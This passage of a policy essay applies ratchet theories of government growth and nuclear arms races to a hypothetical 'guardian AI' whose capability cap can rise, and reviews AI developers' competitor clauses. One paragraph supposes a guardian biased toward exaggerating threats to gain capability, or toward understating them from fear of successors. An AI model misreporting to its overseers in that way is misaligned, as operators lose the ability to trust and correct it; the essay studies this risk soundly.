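The best-known ratchet theory comes from Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that the American government grew suddenly during the world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank after each crisis but stayed larger than it would have been at its earlier rate of growth. New agencies and legal precedents outlived the emergencies. Higgs put even more weight on changes in belief. People who had lived under wartime controls found that many warnings about the controls had been exaggerated, and they objected less the next time.

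Opinion could shift in a guardian's favor in the same way. If its operators raised the cap in an emergency and several quiet years followed, the new level would come to seem safe and the people who had warned against it would look foolish. Quiet years are some evidence of safety, but they are weak evidence of how the guardian would behave in a crisis it has not yet faced.

American public finances around the Second World War fit Higgs's theory well. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016) report in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.* that defence spending rose from about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the 1930s to 43 per cent in 1944, then fell to 6.8 per cent by 1948. Federal revenue rose from about 7 per cent of GDP in 1939 to nearly 20 per cent in 1943, and afterwards stayed between 14.5 and 18 per cent. Defence spending as a share of GDP therefore fell by more than four fifths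 from its peak, while federal revenue stayed at about twice its pre-war share.

They attribute the difference to how the spare money was used. The war had improved tax collection and made high taxes the starting point for any negotiation. Once the armed forces needed less, poorer voters and the richer politicians who controlled Congress's agenda could both gain from cutting taxes somewhat and spending the rest of the money on veterans' benefits and pensions. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *Defense Spending and Redistribution Across Booms and Busts*, add that during economic booms, when growth supplied the revenue, military cuts were followed by lasting increases in such payments. How much of a wartime expansion is put to new use may therefore depend partly on the state of the economy.

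The theory is weaker as a general explanation. These figures come from a table of government spending as a percentage of GDP in Higgs's own encyclopedia entry. Britain fought in both world wars and Sweden in neither.

| Year | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 1920 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| 1937 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 1960 | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| 1980 | 43.0 | 60.1 |

Britain's share doubled over the First World War and did not come back down, which is consistent with a ratchet, while Sweden's hardly changed. But by 1960 the two were almost level, and by 1980 Sweden's was far higher. If Britain would have followed a similar path without the wars, which is debatable, the wars only made its spending rise sooner.

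Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested ratchet theories on 207 years of Swedish data and 177 years of British data. They checked whether spending as a share of GDP rises more in bad economic years than it falls in good ones, and found no consistent evidence of this in either country. The data from between the world wars showed signs of it, but the samples were small and the result was statistically significant only in Britain. After 1948 British spending did adjust unevenly, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in its share up to 1984. However, it rose fastest in good years, contrary to what a theory about crises predicts.

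Their test suits recessions better than wars. It leaves out the years from 1914 to 1922 and adjusts for outliers from the Second World War, which removes much of what Higgs wanted to explain. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers statistical critics by pointing to the young Americans who gained contacts and a taste for power in wartime government and took them back to their law offices and classrooms. He says no econometrician could find this legacy in a series of figures. He may be right, but relying on effects that can't be measured also makes his theory harder to disprove.

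In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) question the claim that each emergency permanently expands a government's constitutional powers. They object that nobody has explained what lets those powers rise but stops them falling. They think technological and demographic change is a more plausible cause of the growth in presidential power, and note that individual rights have expanded too. They also doubt that people would rationally consent to permanent expansions of power in an emergency. Similarly, operators who knew that a cap on the guardian's capability would never come down might hesitate to raise it, which would slow the growth in capability but could leave the guardian too weak in a real emergency.

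In at least one case, the law itself makes an increase in power hard to reverse. According to Weitzman (2021), the American National Emergencies Act, as amended, gives the president crisis powers that even majorities in both houses of Congress cannot take away, because the president can declare an emergency alone and veto a resolution to end it. A guardian's founding treaty could have the same effect if it let any one government demand an upgrade but required all of them to approve a reduction. If it instead required all of them to approve an upgrade and let any one demand a reduction, the cap on the guardian's capability would be hard to raise and easy to lower. So whether the permission is one-way depends a good deal on how its designers write it.

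### Why operators may leave the cap where it is

Even if the rules allow a reduction, the operators may not want one. If the guardian is too weak, a rival might build something catastrophic and everybody will know whom to blame, whereas nothing may go wrong for years if it is too strong. Durevall and Henrekson mention loss aversion and status quo bias as possible psychological causes of ratchets, and both would make a reduction feel riskier than it is.

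A ratchet does not arise just because being too weak is worse than being too strong. If being one unit too weak is nine times as bad as being one unit too strong, the operators should raise the cap until there is a 90 per cent chance that it is high enough. Raising it further would add more risk than it removes. If they estimate the rival at 40, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4, the right cap is about 68 instead of 60. But if the rival falls to 30 and they are just as sure of the new estimate, the right cap falls to about 53.

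Operators may be less sure of their estimate after a threat declines, because a test can show that a rival has a capability but not that it has given one up. If the estimate falls from 40 to 30 while its standard deviation rises from 4 to 12, the right cap is still about 68, so rational operators have no reason to lower it.

Organisations may also come to depend on the new level. If banks and hospitals let an upgraded guardian defend their networks, they will oppose its removal even if they never asked for the upgrade. The veterans and pensioners in Beetsma and colleagues' account were beneficiaries of this kind. Hall and Yonk give a more recent example, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. They summarise a study which found that the government kept funding the vaccines after the emergency ended and that the partnerships between agencies survived.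 This is weaker evidence, because the virus was still circulating, so some continued funding would have made sense anyway.

Rivals are another obstacle, because they tend to keep what they have built. A government that cancels a programme still has its engineers and chips, and a company that goes bankrupt sells its equipment to somebody else. If the rival in the earlier example stops expanding at 80 and dismantles nothing, even a fully reversible cap stays at 120. Nobody can scrap a published training method the way the navies of the 1920s could scrap battleships in front of witnesses. The operators also have to decide what to measure. If they count everything a rival could rebuild within six months, their estimate will hardly fall. If they count only what the rival is running today, it can store its best system until they lower the cap.

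The operators may also have to rely on the guardian's own advice about the cap, since assessing rival AI systems is part of its job. Friedrich Hayek had a similar worry about government agencies, whose staff are nearly the only people with the expertise to judge whether their programmes are worthwhile. A guardian might exaggerate threats because its training penalised missed dangers more than false alarms, or because greater capability would help it pursue almost any goal. It could also understate threats, since Salib expects AI systems to fear more capable successors. No guardian exists, so there is no such advice to examine.

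A small bias would matter if the rival reacts. If the guardian consistently overstates the rival's strength by 10 per cent, the operators in effect apply a margin of 1.65 instead of 1.5. With the same reactive rival as before, the guardian settles at about 94 instead of 60. Correcting the bias would bring the cap down if the rule is reversible, but the operators would first have to discover the bias, and they would normally ask the guardian.

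### A cap that rises when the rival stands still

A one-way cap can rise without any scare, because estimates of a rival's strength vary by chance. Suppose the rival's true strength stays at 40, and the operators estimate it repeatedly with independent, normally distributed errors, again with a standard deviation of 4. Under a reversible rule, the cap would fluctuate around 60. If the cap instead follows the highest estimate so far, each new high raises it and lower estimates never bring it back down.

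| Estimates so far | Expected cap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 100 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 83 |

The drift slows because record-high estimates become rarer and tend to beat the previous record by less. If the errors are independent, every estimate so far is equally likely to be the highest, so the 11th has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the first 10, and the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance of beating the first 100. But the drift never stops, because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so an error larger than any before is always possible.

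In this example the damage is modest. With monthly estimates, the cap rises by a quarter in a little over eight years. It would reach 90 only after an overestimate of five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million estimates, or once in roughly 290,000 years. If errors had a fixed maximum, the cap would never exceed the level implied by that maximum.

Errors in real estimates could do more harm. An upgrade rule follows the strongest rival, so the operators have to estimate every rival's capability each month. If ten rivals all stand at 40, that makes a hundred estimates in ten months. Even a reversible cap would then average about 69, because each month the operators would respond to the highest of ten noisy estimates. Intelligence agencies also occasionally make large errors that a normal distribution would make nearly impossible. One misread test that put a rival at 70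 would raise a one-way cap to 105 in a single step.

If chance errors raised the guardian from 60 to 69, the reactive rival from the earlier example would grow in response from 40 to about 45, and later estimates would start from that higher level. Correcting the original errors would not undo this if the cap stayed the same.

### What has to change before a cap comes down

Ratchets sometimes reverse. American defence spending fell steeply between 1944 and 1948, and Durevall and Henrekson report that Sweden's government spending eventually fell by almost ten percentage points of GDP. Anyone who thinks capability increases are permanent has to explain reductions this large.

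Both reversals came after something else had changed. By 1948 Germany and Japan had surrendered and were under occupation, so nobody could mistake the end of the threat for a bluff. Wartime taxes had also risen above what either the typical voter or the leaders of Congress wanted. In Sweden, many observers thought the harm from high spending was apparent by the mid-1970s, but it took severe economic crises to bring the spending down.

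Lowering a guardian's cap would similarly require a visible end to the threat and a burden that falls on somebody with the authority to lower it. The second condition is harder to meet. High taxes hurt every year, whereas the operators of an unnecessarily capable guardian may notice almost no harm until it misbehaves. The equivalent of Sweden's crises might be an accident that frightened everyone, but if it happened because people had lost control of the guardian, they might no longer be able to lower the cap.

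The other causes call for more specific changes. Hospitals and banks need another way to protect their networks before they will accept a weaker guardian. Rivals have to give up equipment where inspectors can see it, or the operators' uncertainty will keep the cap high. A government that can block a reduction has to either want the reduction or lose its veto.

These changes could lower the cap and the capability in use, but reducing the stock would take more work. Ritchie argues that removing an established technology means breaking the links between its materials, the skills of its workers, the meaning people attach to it and the institutions that support it. For a guardian, that could mean retiring chips, breaking up the team that trained it and closing the office that would order a replacement. The operators might then need years, rather than a day, to return to the higher level. Rivals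 would have good reason to value that delay, even though the methods would still be publicly available.

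## What drove the growth of nuclear arsenals, and what reduced them

The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals for about forty years and then dismantled most of them. Their history is therefore useful for testing the claims that rivals drive each other to build more arms and that they rarely cut back afterward. AI policy researchers draw on it more than on the naval races, although the comparison with AI has serious limits.

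### Stockpiles since 1945

The table below covers military stockpiles, meaning warheads that armed forces could use, and leaves out retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The American figures up to 2010 are declassified official counts. The Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates and could be wrong by thousands in the peak years. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count for the Federation of American Scientists.

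| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 1978 | 24,400 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000 | 56,000 |
| 2000 | 10,600 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 2010 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,700 |

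The world total, including retired warheads, fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a drop of more than four fifths. It is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that usable warheads increased by about 130 during 2025, though part of this reflects a revised estimate of Russia's stockpile. It was the ninth annual increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Countries may soon add more warheads each year than the United States and Russia dismantle, which would make the world total rise too.

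China kept a couple of hundred warheads for decades, but had around 600 by January 2025 and about 620 a year later. The American defence department predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 by 2030. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though Kristensen and Korda expect its warhead stockpile to remain much smaller than either country's.

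The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. The two governments had stopped publishing the required counts in 2023. Both could now deploy more warheads without making new ones, because they hold many in reserve. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Russia could load more warheads onto each of its missiles, while the United States could add warheads to existing launchers or bring empty ones back into use. The latest estimates mostly describe January 2026, before the treaty expired, so they cannot show whether either country has done this.

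### McNamara's account

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known version of the argument that each side's nuclear arsenal drove the growth of the other's. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that a nuclear build-up by either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, triggers a reaction by the other, whatever the two sides intend. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and said it fuelled the arms race. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) reprints the passage and notes that McNamara had not always thought this way. In a private conversation in December 1962, McNamara advised President Kennedy to work out what the strategic forces required, then "double it and buy it".

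In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) still argued for cautious planning, saying that security depends on assuming the worst plausible case and being able to cope with it. If two governments both follow this advice, each will prepare for more than the other has, much like the two frightened states in the spiral model.

The "missile gap" seems to be an example of a false alarm that helped to produce a real buildup. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials expected it to deploy intercontinental missiles faster than the United States could, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the CIA had different estimates of the balance, which he did not understand until later. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that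 the gap was in America's favour, but the United States continued its large missile programme. In 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 launchers on submarines, which Soviet planners then had to take into account.

Missile defence supports McNamara's account more strongly, because the reaction was designed to defeat what had provoked it. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming warheads. McNamara argued that if the United States built a heavy one, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had explained this to a bemused Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June (National Security Archive, 2021).

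By then the Soviet Union had begun to build defences around Moscow. The United States was developing missiles that could each carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, partly to get past such defences. A defence able to stop 100 warheads could stop all those from 100 single-warhead missiles, but if each missile carried three, 200 would get through. The Americans began to deploy these missiles in 1970, and the Soviets had their own by the middle of the decade.

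The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept missile defences small, which removed much of the original reason for putting multiple warheads on each missile, yet both countries kept these warheads and built many more. Planners also wanted multiple warheads because they could hit more targets, so the warheads might have spread without any missile defence, and the episode is not clear evidence of a ratchet. Domestic bargaining also added to the growth. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, the Senate approved the 1972 agreements in return for an extensive programme of new American weapons.

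McNamara's decision that the United States would build a light missile defence system against China also fits his theory badly. He announced it in the same speech in which he warned against missile defence. Morton Halperin, who had worked for him, later wrote an account of the decision that centred on bureaucratic and domestic politics.

### What American forecasters expected

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought people repeated the action-reaction story without checking it. If exaggerated fear was driving the race, American officials should have expected more Soviet weapons than the Soviets went on to build. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he collected the long-term forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress in their annual statements since 1962. He found 51 that he could check against what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972. Most forecasts gave a range, so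 the table uses the midpoint.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the forecast range was too low in 42 of the 51 cases. The forecasters did worse than the table shows, because some of the launchers already existed or were under construction when they made their predictions. Counting only later additions, the Soviets built about three times as many intercontinental missile launchers as the middle forecast and twice as many launchers on submarines. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. The Soviets had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles at about that time, and 570 two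 years later.

Wohlstetter suspected that Americans had projected their own ideas onto the Soviets. Many American strategists thought a few hundred missiles were enough to destroy an enemy's cities, so they assumed the Soviets would stop there. He also argued that the missile gap was a misleading example, because American officials overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles but underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly the same amount.

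The sequel, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), examined what the United States had done. The US budget for strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, fell from peaks of over $19 billion between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of US strategic weapons had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of these weapons peaked in 1964, at about 30 per cent above the 1972 figure. The number of warheads for attacking the Soviet Union increased by about half after 1960, but they were much smaller on average. Wohlstetter thought that anyone who spoke of a race should be able to point to a rising trend, but he found that most measures had fallen.

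He also questioned the assumption that a bigger threat always brings a bigger response. McNamara rejected a heavy missile defence because the Soviets could add missiles more easily than the Americans could stop them, so expecting a bigger threat led him to build less. Conversely, the Soviets may have built more missiles than the Americans partly because they did not expect the Americans to respond.

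These findings discredit the idea that the United States always exaggerated the threat, but they are weaker evidence against the rest of McNamara's account. Wohlstetter's forecasts start after the missile gap, and his budget figures start when American spending was already near its peak, so his data leave out most of the American build-up. His test also covers only one side, so Soviet deployments that surprised Washington may still have been a response to the American lead.

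Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, defended the action-reaction view. He thought if the United States bought unnecessary weapons as bargaining chips, the Soviet Union would build comparable ones. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, also supported arms control but was less hopeful. He said the Soviets built up when the Americans did, and also when the Americans slowed down. In terms of Richardson's equations, Brown was describing large background growth, which American restraint could not affect.

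### Targets that justified weapons

The historian David Rosenberg looked for the cause of the growth inside the American government. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, summarises his 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill", which follows the rise of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organisation that ran long-range bombers and missiles. Intelligence officers kept finding new targets in the Soviet Union, and the command used the growing list to demand more weapons. The Army and Navy had serious doubts about this but could not stop a more powerful competitor, and neither could President Eisenhower, who shared their concerns.

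The US military wanted a large arsenal before any rival had a bomb. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The United States then had material for one or two, and the first Soviet test was four years away. When Strategic Air Command calculated what it would need in 1959, it listed 1,100 airfields and 1,200 population centres as targets, according to Motherboard's *The US Declassifies Its 1959 List of Cold War Nuke Targets*.

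Planners also assigned many targets several weapons each. If the United States had struck first on warning of an attack, its war plan for 1962 would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets. The planners wanted a 75 per cent chance that the weapons needed for each target would arrive. If one bomb is enough and half the bombers get through, this takes two bombers per target, while a 97 per cent chance takes five. Their standard for damage was also demanding, as they wanted three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon.

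The Navy proposed a much lower requirement in 1959. It argued that the power to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet cities was enough, and that 45 missile submarines would nearly provide it. The Navy stood to gain from this plan because it would have owned the submarines and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, had been losing influence and money to the Air Force. The proposal appealed to people who wanted to save money, but officials judged it too risky.

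Rosenberg's explanation partly overlaps with McNamara's. A new Soviet airfield or missile base gave Strategic Air Command a real reason to add a target. In a discussion published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rosenberg says that between 1945 and 1960 the West came to rely on nuclear weapons against Soviet conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. The American arsenal was partly a response to Soviet tanks and soldiers, which would have been expensive to match with conventional forces.

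### How much each account explains

The timing of the two build-ups suggests that Soviet warheads explain little of the American growth up to 1960. By then the United States had three fifths of the warheads it would have at its peak, while the Soviet stockpile was less than a tenth as large as the American one. Target lists, competition between the services and the wish to avoid paying for a larger army explain that growth better. Reaction to the Soviet Union probably mattered more over the next seven years, when the Americans were still responding to the missile gap.

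Soviet growth came later. Between 1967 and 1978 the Soviet stockpile tripled while the American one fell by about a fifth. The Soviets could still have been reacting to the American stockpile, because a country with fewer weapons than it wants will keep building even if its opponent is cutting. If the Soviets wanted as many warheads as the Americans (a response ratio of 1), they should have stopped building in about 1978. But they added another 15,000 by 1986, although the American total hardly changed.

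Britain, France and China had only about 1,000 warheads combined, too few to explain the Soviet increase after 1978. The Soviets may have worried about the accuracy of newer American missiles, or factories and ministries may have kept producing because nobody made them stop. Stockpile totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Reaction to the other side's warheads is a poor explanation for American growth up to 1960 and Soviet growth after 1978. Those two periods account for nearly half of the warheads the two countries added on the way to their peaks. Reaction is a plausible cause of the rest, but some of that growth would have happened anyway. So at most a little over half of the increase fits premise 2, the claim that rivals build in response to each other. Reaction explains the kinds of weapons the two sides chose, especially multiple warheads, better than how many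 they built. Trachtenberg, a recent critic of McNamara's account, goes too far if he means that reaction explains nothing, but he is right that neither build-ups nor restraint by one side reliably led the other to do the same.

Rosenberg's explanation suggests another way for a guardian's cap to rise, which the upgrade rule does not mention. Under the rule, operators compare the guardian with its strongest rival. They might instead add up the capability needed to handle every threat at the same time, such as hidden data centres, stolen models and automated cyberattacks. If ten threats each require 3 units of capability, the guardian needs 30. If analysts then identify ten more of the same size, it needs 60, even though no rival has become stronger.

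A more capable guardian would probably find more threats, just as better intelligence lengthened the Air Force's target list. Caution would also increase the requirement. If analysts, planners, engineers and a governing board each add a defensible 20 per cent to be safe, the requirement slightly more than doubles. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and still could not control a process like this, so a less experienced board might find it very difficult, especially if the guardian helped write the list of threats.

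### What brought the numbers down

The American stockpile shrank by about a quarter between 1967 and 1986, although no treaty limited the total number of warheads. The armed forces were retiring older weapons, including many designed to shoot down bombers. But Soviet production more than made up for this, and the world total did not start to fall until the late 1980s.

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, the Soviet economy could not easily support the country's military spending, and he strongly wanted to end the confrontation. In December 1987 he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. These were a small part of the two arsenals,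 and the treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads.

Much larger cuts followed, and the official American counts show how quickly they came.

| Year | American warheads | Events of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 23,600 | The two governments sign the INF Treaty |
| 1989 | 22,200 | Communist governments fall across eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 19,000 | The two governments sign START; both presidents announce unilateral cuts; the Soviet Union dissolves |
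| 1992 | 13,700 | The United States withdraws most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad |
| 1994 | 11,000 | START enters into force in December |

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. A month later, a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who would control Soviet weapons. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, without waiting for an agreement. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. These announcements gave neither country the right to inspect the other's measures. Within a year, the American stockpile had fallen by more than a quarter.

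The treaties therefore came after the political change had begun. The United States had already cut its stockpile to about half its 1990 size when START entered into force in December 1994. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit arms control agreements for the reductions, but that the great majority happened in the 1990s. The order of events makes the end of the rivalry the more likely main cause. Still, the INF Treaty preceded the collapse of the Soviet bloc and may have helped each side believe that the other had changed.

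Rivals can also react to each other by cutting their arsenals, as Richardson's equations allow. In the 1991 exchange, Bush cut first and Gorbachev followed. This was an easy case, though, because both governments wanted to get rid of weapons that had lost most of their military purpose and might fall into the wrong hands.

Treaties did more to make the reductions dependable than to start them. Each country could count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers in satellite photographs, and inspectors could visit bases to check what the photographs did not show. START's negotiators avoided having to count every warhead by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile. None of the treaties provided for inspectors to watch warheads being destroyed, so the treaties worked mainly by limiting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them.

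The American stockpile is about as large as it was in 1956, and the Russian one is about as large as in the early 1960s. But Kristensen and colleagues call comparisons with the 1950s misleading, because today's forces are vastly more capable. The designers of the first American intercontinental missiles expected half of them to miss by more than three to five nautical miles. Wohlstetter reported that accuracy had already improved enormously by 1974.

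The materials for a larger arsenal also remain. The United States stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, along with perhaps 4,000 of the components that give a thermonuclear weapon most of its power. The equivalent for a guardian would be withdrawing a model but keeping its weights. The two rivals stopped reducing at several thousand warheads each, while every other nuclear state has a few hundred. In 2025, researchers warned that the era of reductions was ending (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). Large reductions are possible, but it took the collapse of one rival to produce most of them, and they left thousands of warheads and the materials for more.

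### What carries over to a guardian AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. The differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons include the role of private companies, the speed of progress and the lack of a shared fear like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful even if the two cases are not alike, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures and take bold proposals more seriously because governments once considered similar ones.

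In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the weapons. A guardian with a guaranteed margin of superiority has the same political problem as the Baruch Plan, and it is meant to prevent the mutual vulnerability that made the later treaty possible.

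Only governments want nuclear warheads, so most of the demand disappeared when the Cold War ended. AI also has private customers, who would keep paying for better systems even if every government made peace. A guardian AI's operators should therefore not expect a rival's capability to fall as warhead numbers did in the 1990s.

Operators would also find it harder to tell what a rival has. Even for nuclear weapons, forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2020, American military and intelligence officials predicted that Russia's stockpile would grow significantly, driven by short-range weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, find that this increase has not happened so far. Wohlstetter's forecasters made the opposite mistake, underestimating Soviet intercontinental missiles by a third. A similar error would be dangerous for a guardian. If a rival stands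 at 60 but the operators underestimate it by a third, they will think it is at 40. With a margin of 1.5, they will set the cap at 60 and have no lead.

Silos and submarines show up in photographs, but nobody can count AI capability that way. Hatz cites Baker's argument that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before if they focused on chips. She also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips but note that they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Even if inspectors counted every chip, they would not know how much capability a rival's researchers could get out of them.

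The deepest difference may be that, past a certain point, more nuclear weapons add very little. McNamara calculated that 400 warheads of about one megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. A country that is sure it can retaliate on that scale can largely ignore what its rival adds. China seems to have done so for decades, with a response ratio close to zero, when it had a couple of hundred warheads and the superpowers had tens of thousands.

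This limit applies to retaliation against cities, however, not to destroying an enemy's weapons. Wohlstetter describes a 1958 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group, which estimated that about 200 warheads could destroy the main cities of a large country. The study also supposed that the Soviets would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet ones. Going from 4,000 to 500,000 in one full round means a loop gain of 125. Wohlstetter explains that this buildup never happened because half a million missiles would have cost more than the American economy produced in a year, so the government would have given up the aim long before building that many.

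A guardian's job is more like destroying weapons than threatening cities, so only cost or caution would limit how much capability it needs. A rival that only wants to be safe from the guardian has an easier task, because some level of defensive AI might be enough, but that level would not be fixed. Kristensen and Korda think China is now putting some warheads on alert-ready forces to strengthen its ability to strike back after an attack. A country that begins to doubt whether its weapons would survive will want more of them. Similarly, each upgrade that made the guardian better at getting into protected networks could raise the level of defense a rival thinks it needs. Nobody knows whether any level of defensive AI would let a country protect itself reliably and stop caring how far ahead the guardian was.

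## How AI developers' limits have moved when rivals advanced

The closest existing parallel to a guardian AI with an upgrade rule is a company that limits its own AI models and states in writing how competitors' actions could change those limits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published documents that do this. A company's cap is roughly the most capable model it may train or release with its current safeguards. It can raise that cap by improving its safeguards or by requiring fewer of them.

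The comparison is loose because a guardian's operators would want superiority to stop dangerous projects, while these companies mainly want customers, so much of their progress is background growth. There are also only a few cases, and most of what outsiders know about the reasons for each decision comes from the company that made it. It is still worth asking whether a rival's advance caused each change, whether rivals responded to it, and whether the company later reversed it.

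### Two clauses about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI may not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. These two requirements alone would let the limit on capability rise as safeguards improve, but not in response to a rival's progress.

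The framework then adds a clause about rivals. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must also meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
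- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it, but the last condition limits how far the damage can spread. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 40. OpenAI and any other company with the same clause could drop to 41, but no lower. The reaction would therefore stop after one round unless the careless rival had its own reasons to drop further.

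The condition about overall risk is weaker, because it becomes easier to meet as more companies relax their safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting dangerous help from the careless company's model, and an independent 40 per cent chance with each company that has relaxed its safeguards in response. The attacker's overall chance rises from 50 to 70 per cent when the first company relaxes, to 82 per cent after the second and to about 89 per cent after the third. Each company adds less risk than the one before, so the last has the strongest grounds for claiming that it made little difference.

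OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and it would have to announce doing so. If it used the clause, it would have to improve its safeguards whenever the careless rival improved its own, to stay ahead. But the clause sets no point for returning to the original standard.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by a research organisation, says the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the 2024 version, Anthropic noted that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible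 Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite released in February, separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what competitors might do, much as a cautious guardian operator might raise the cap to meet a threat that does not exist yet. The competition was real, though. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks blaming competitive pressure, as the Wall Street Journal did, oversimplifies but is not wrong.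 He reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

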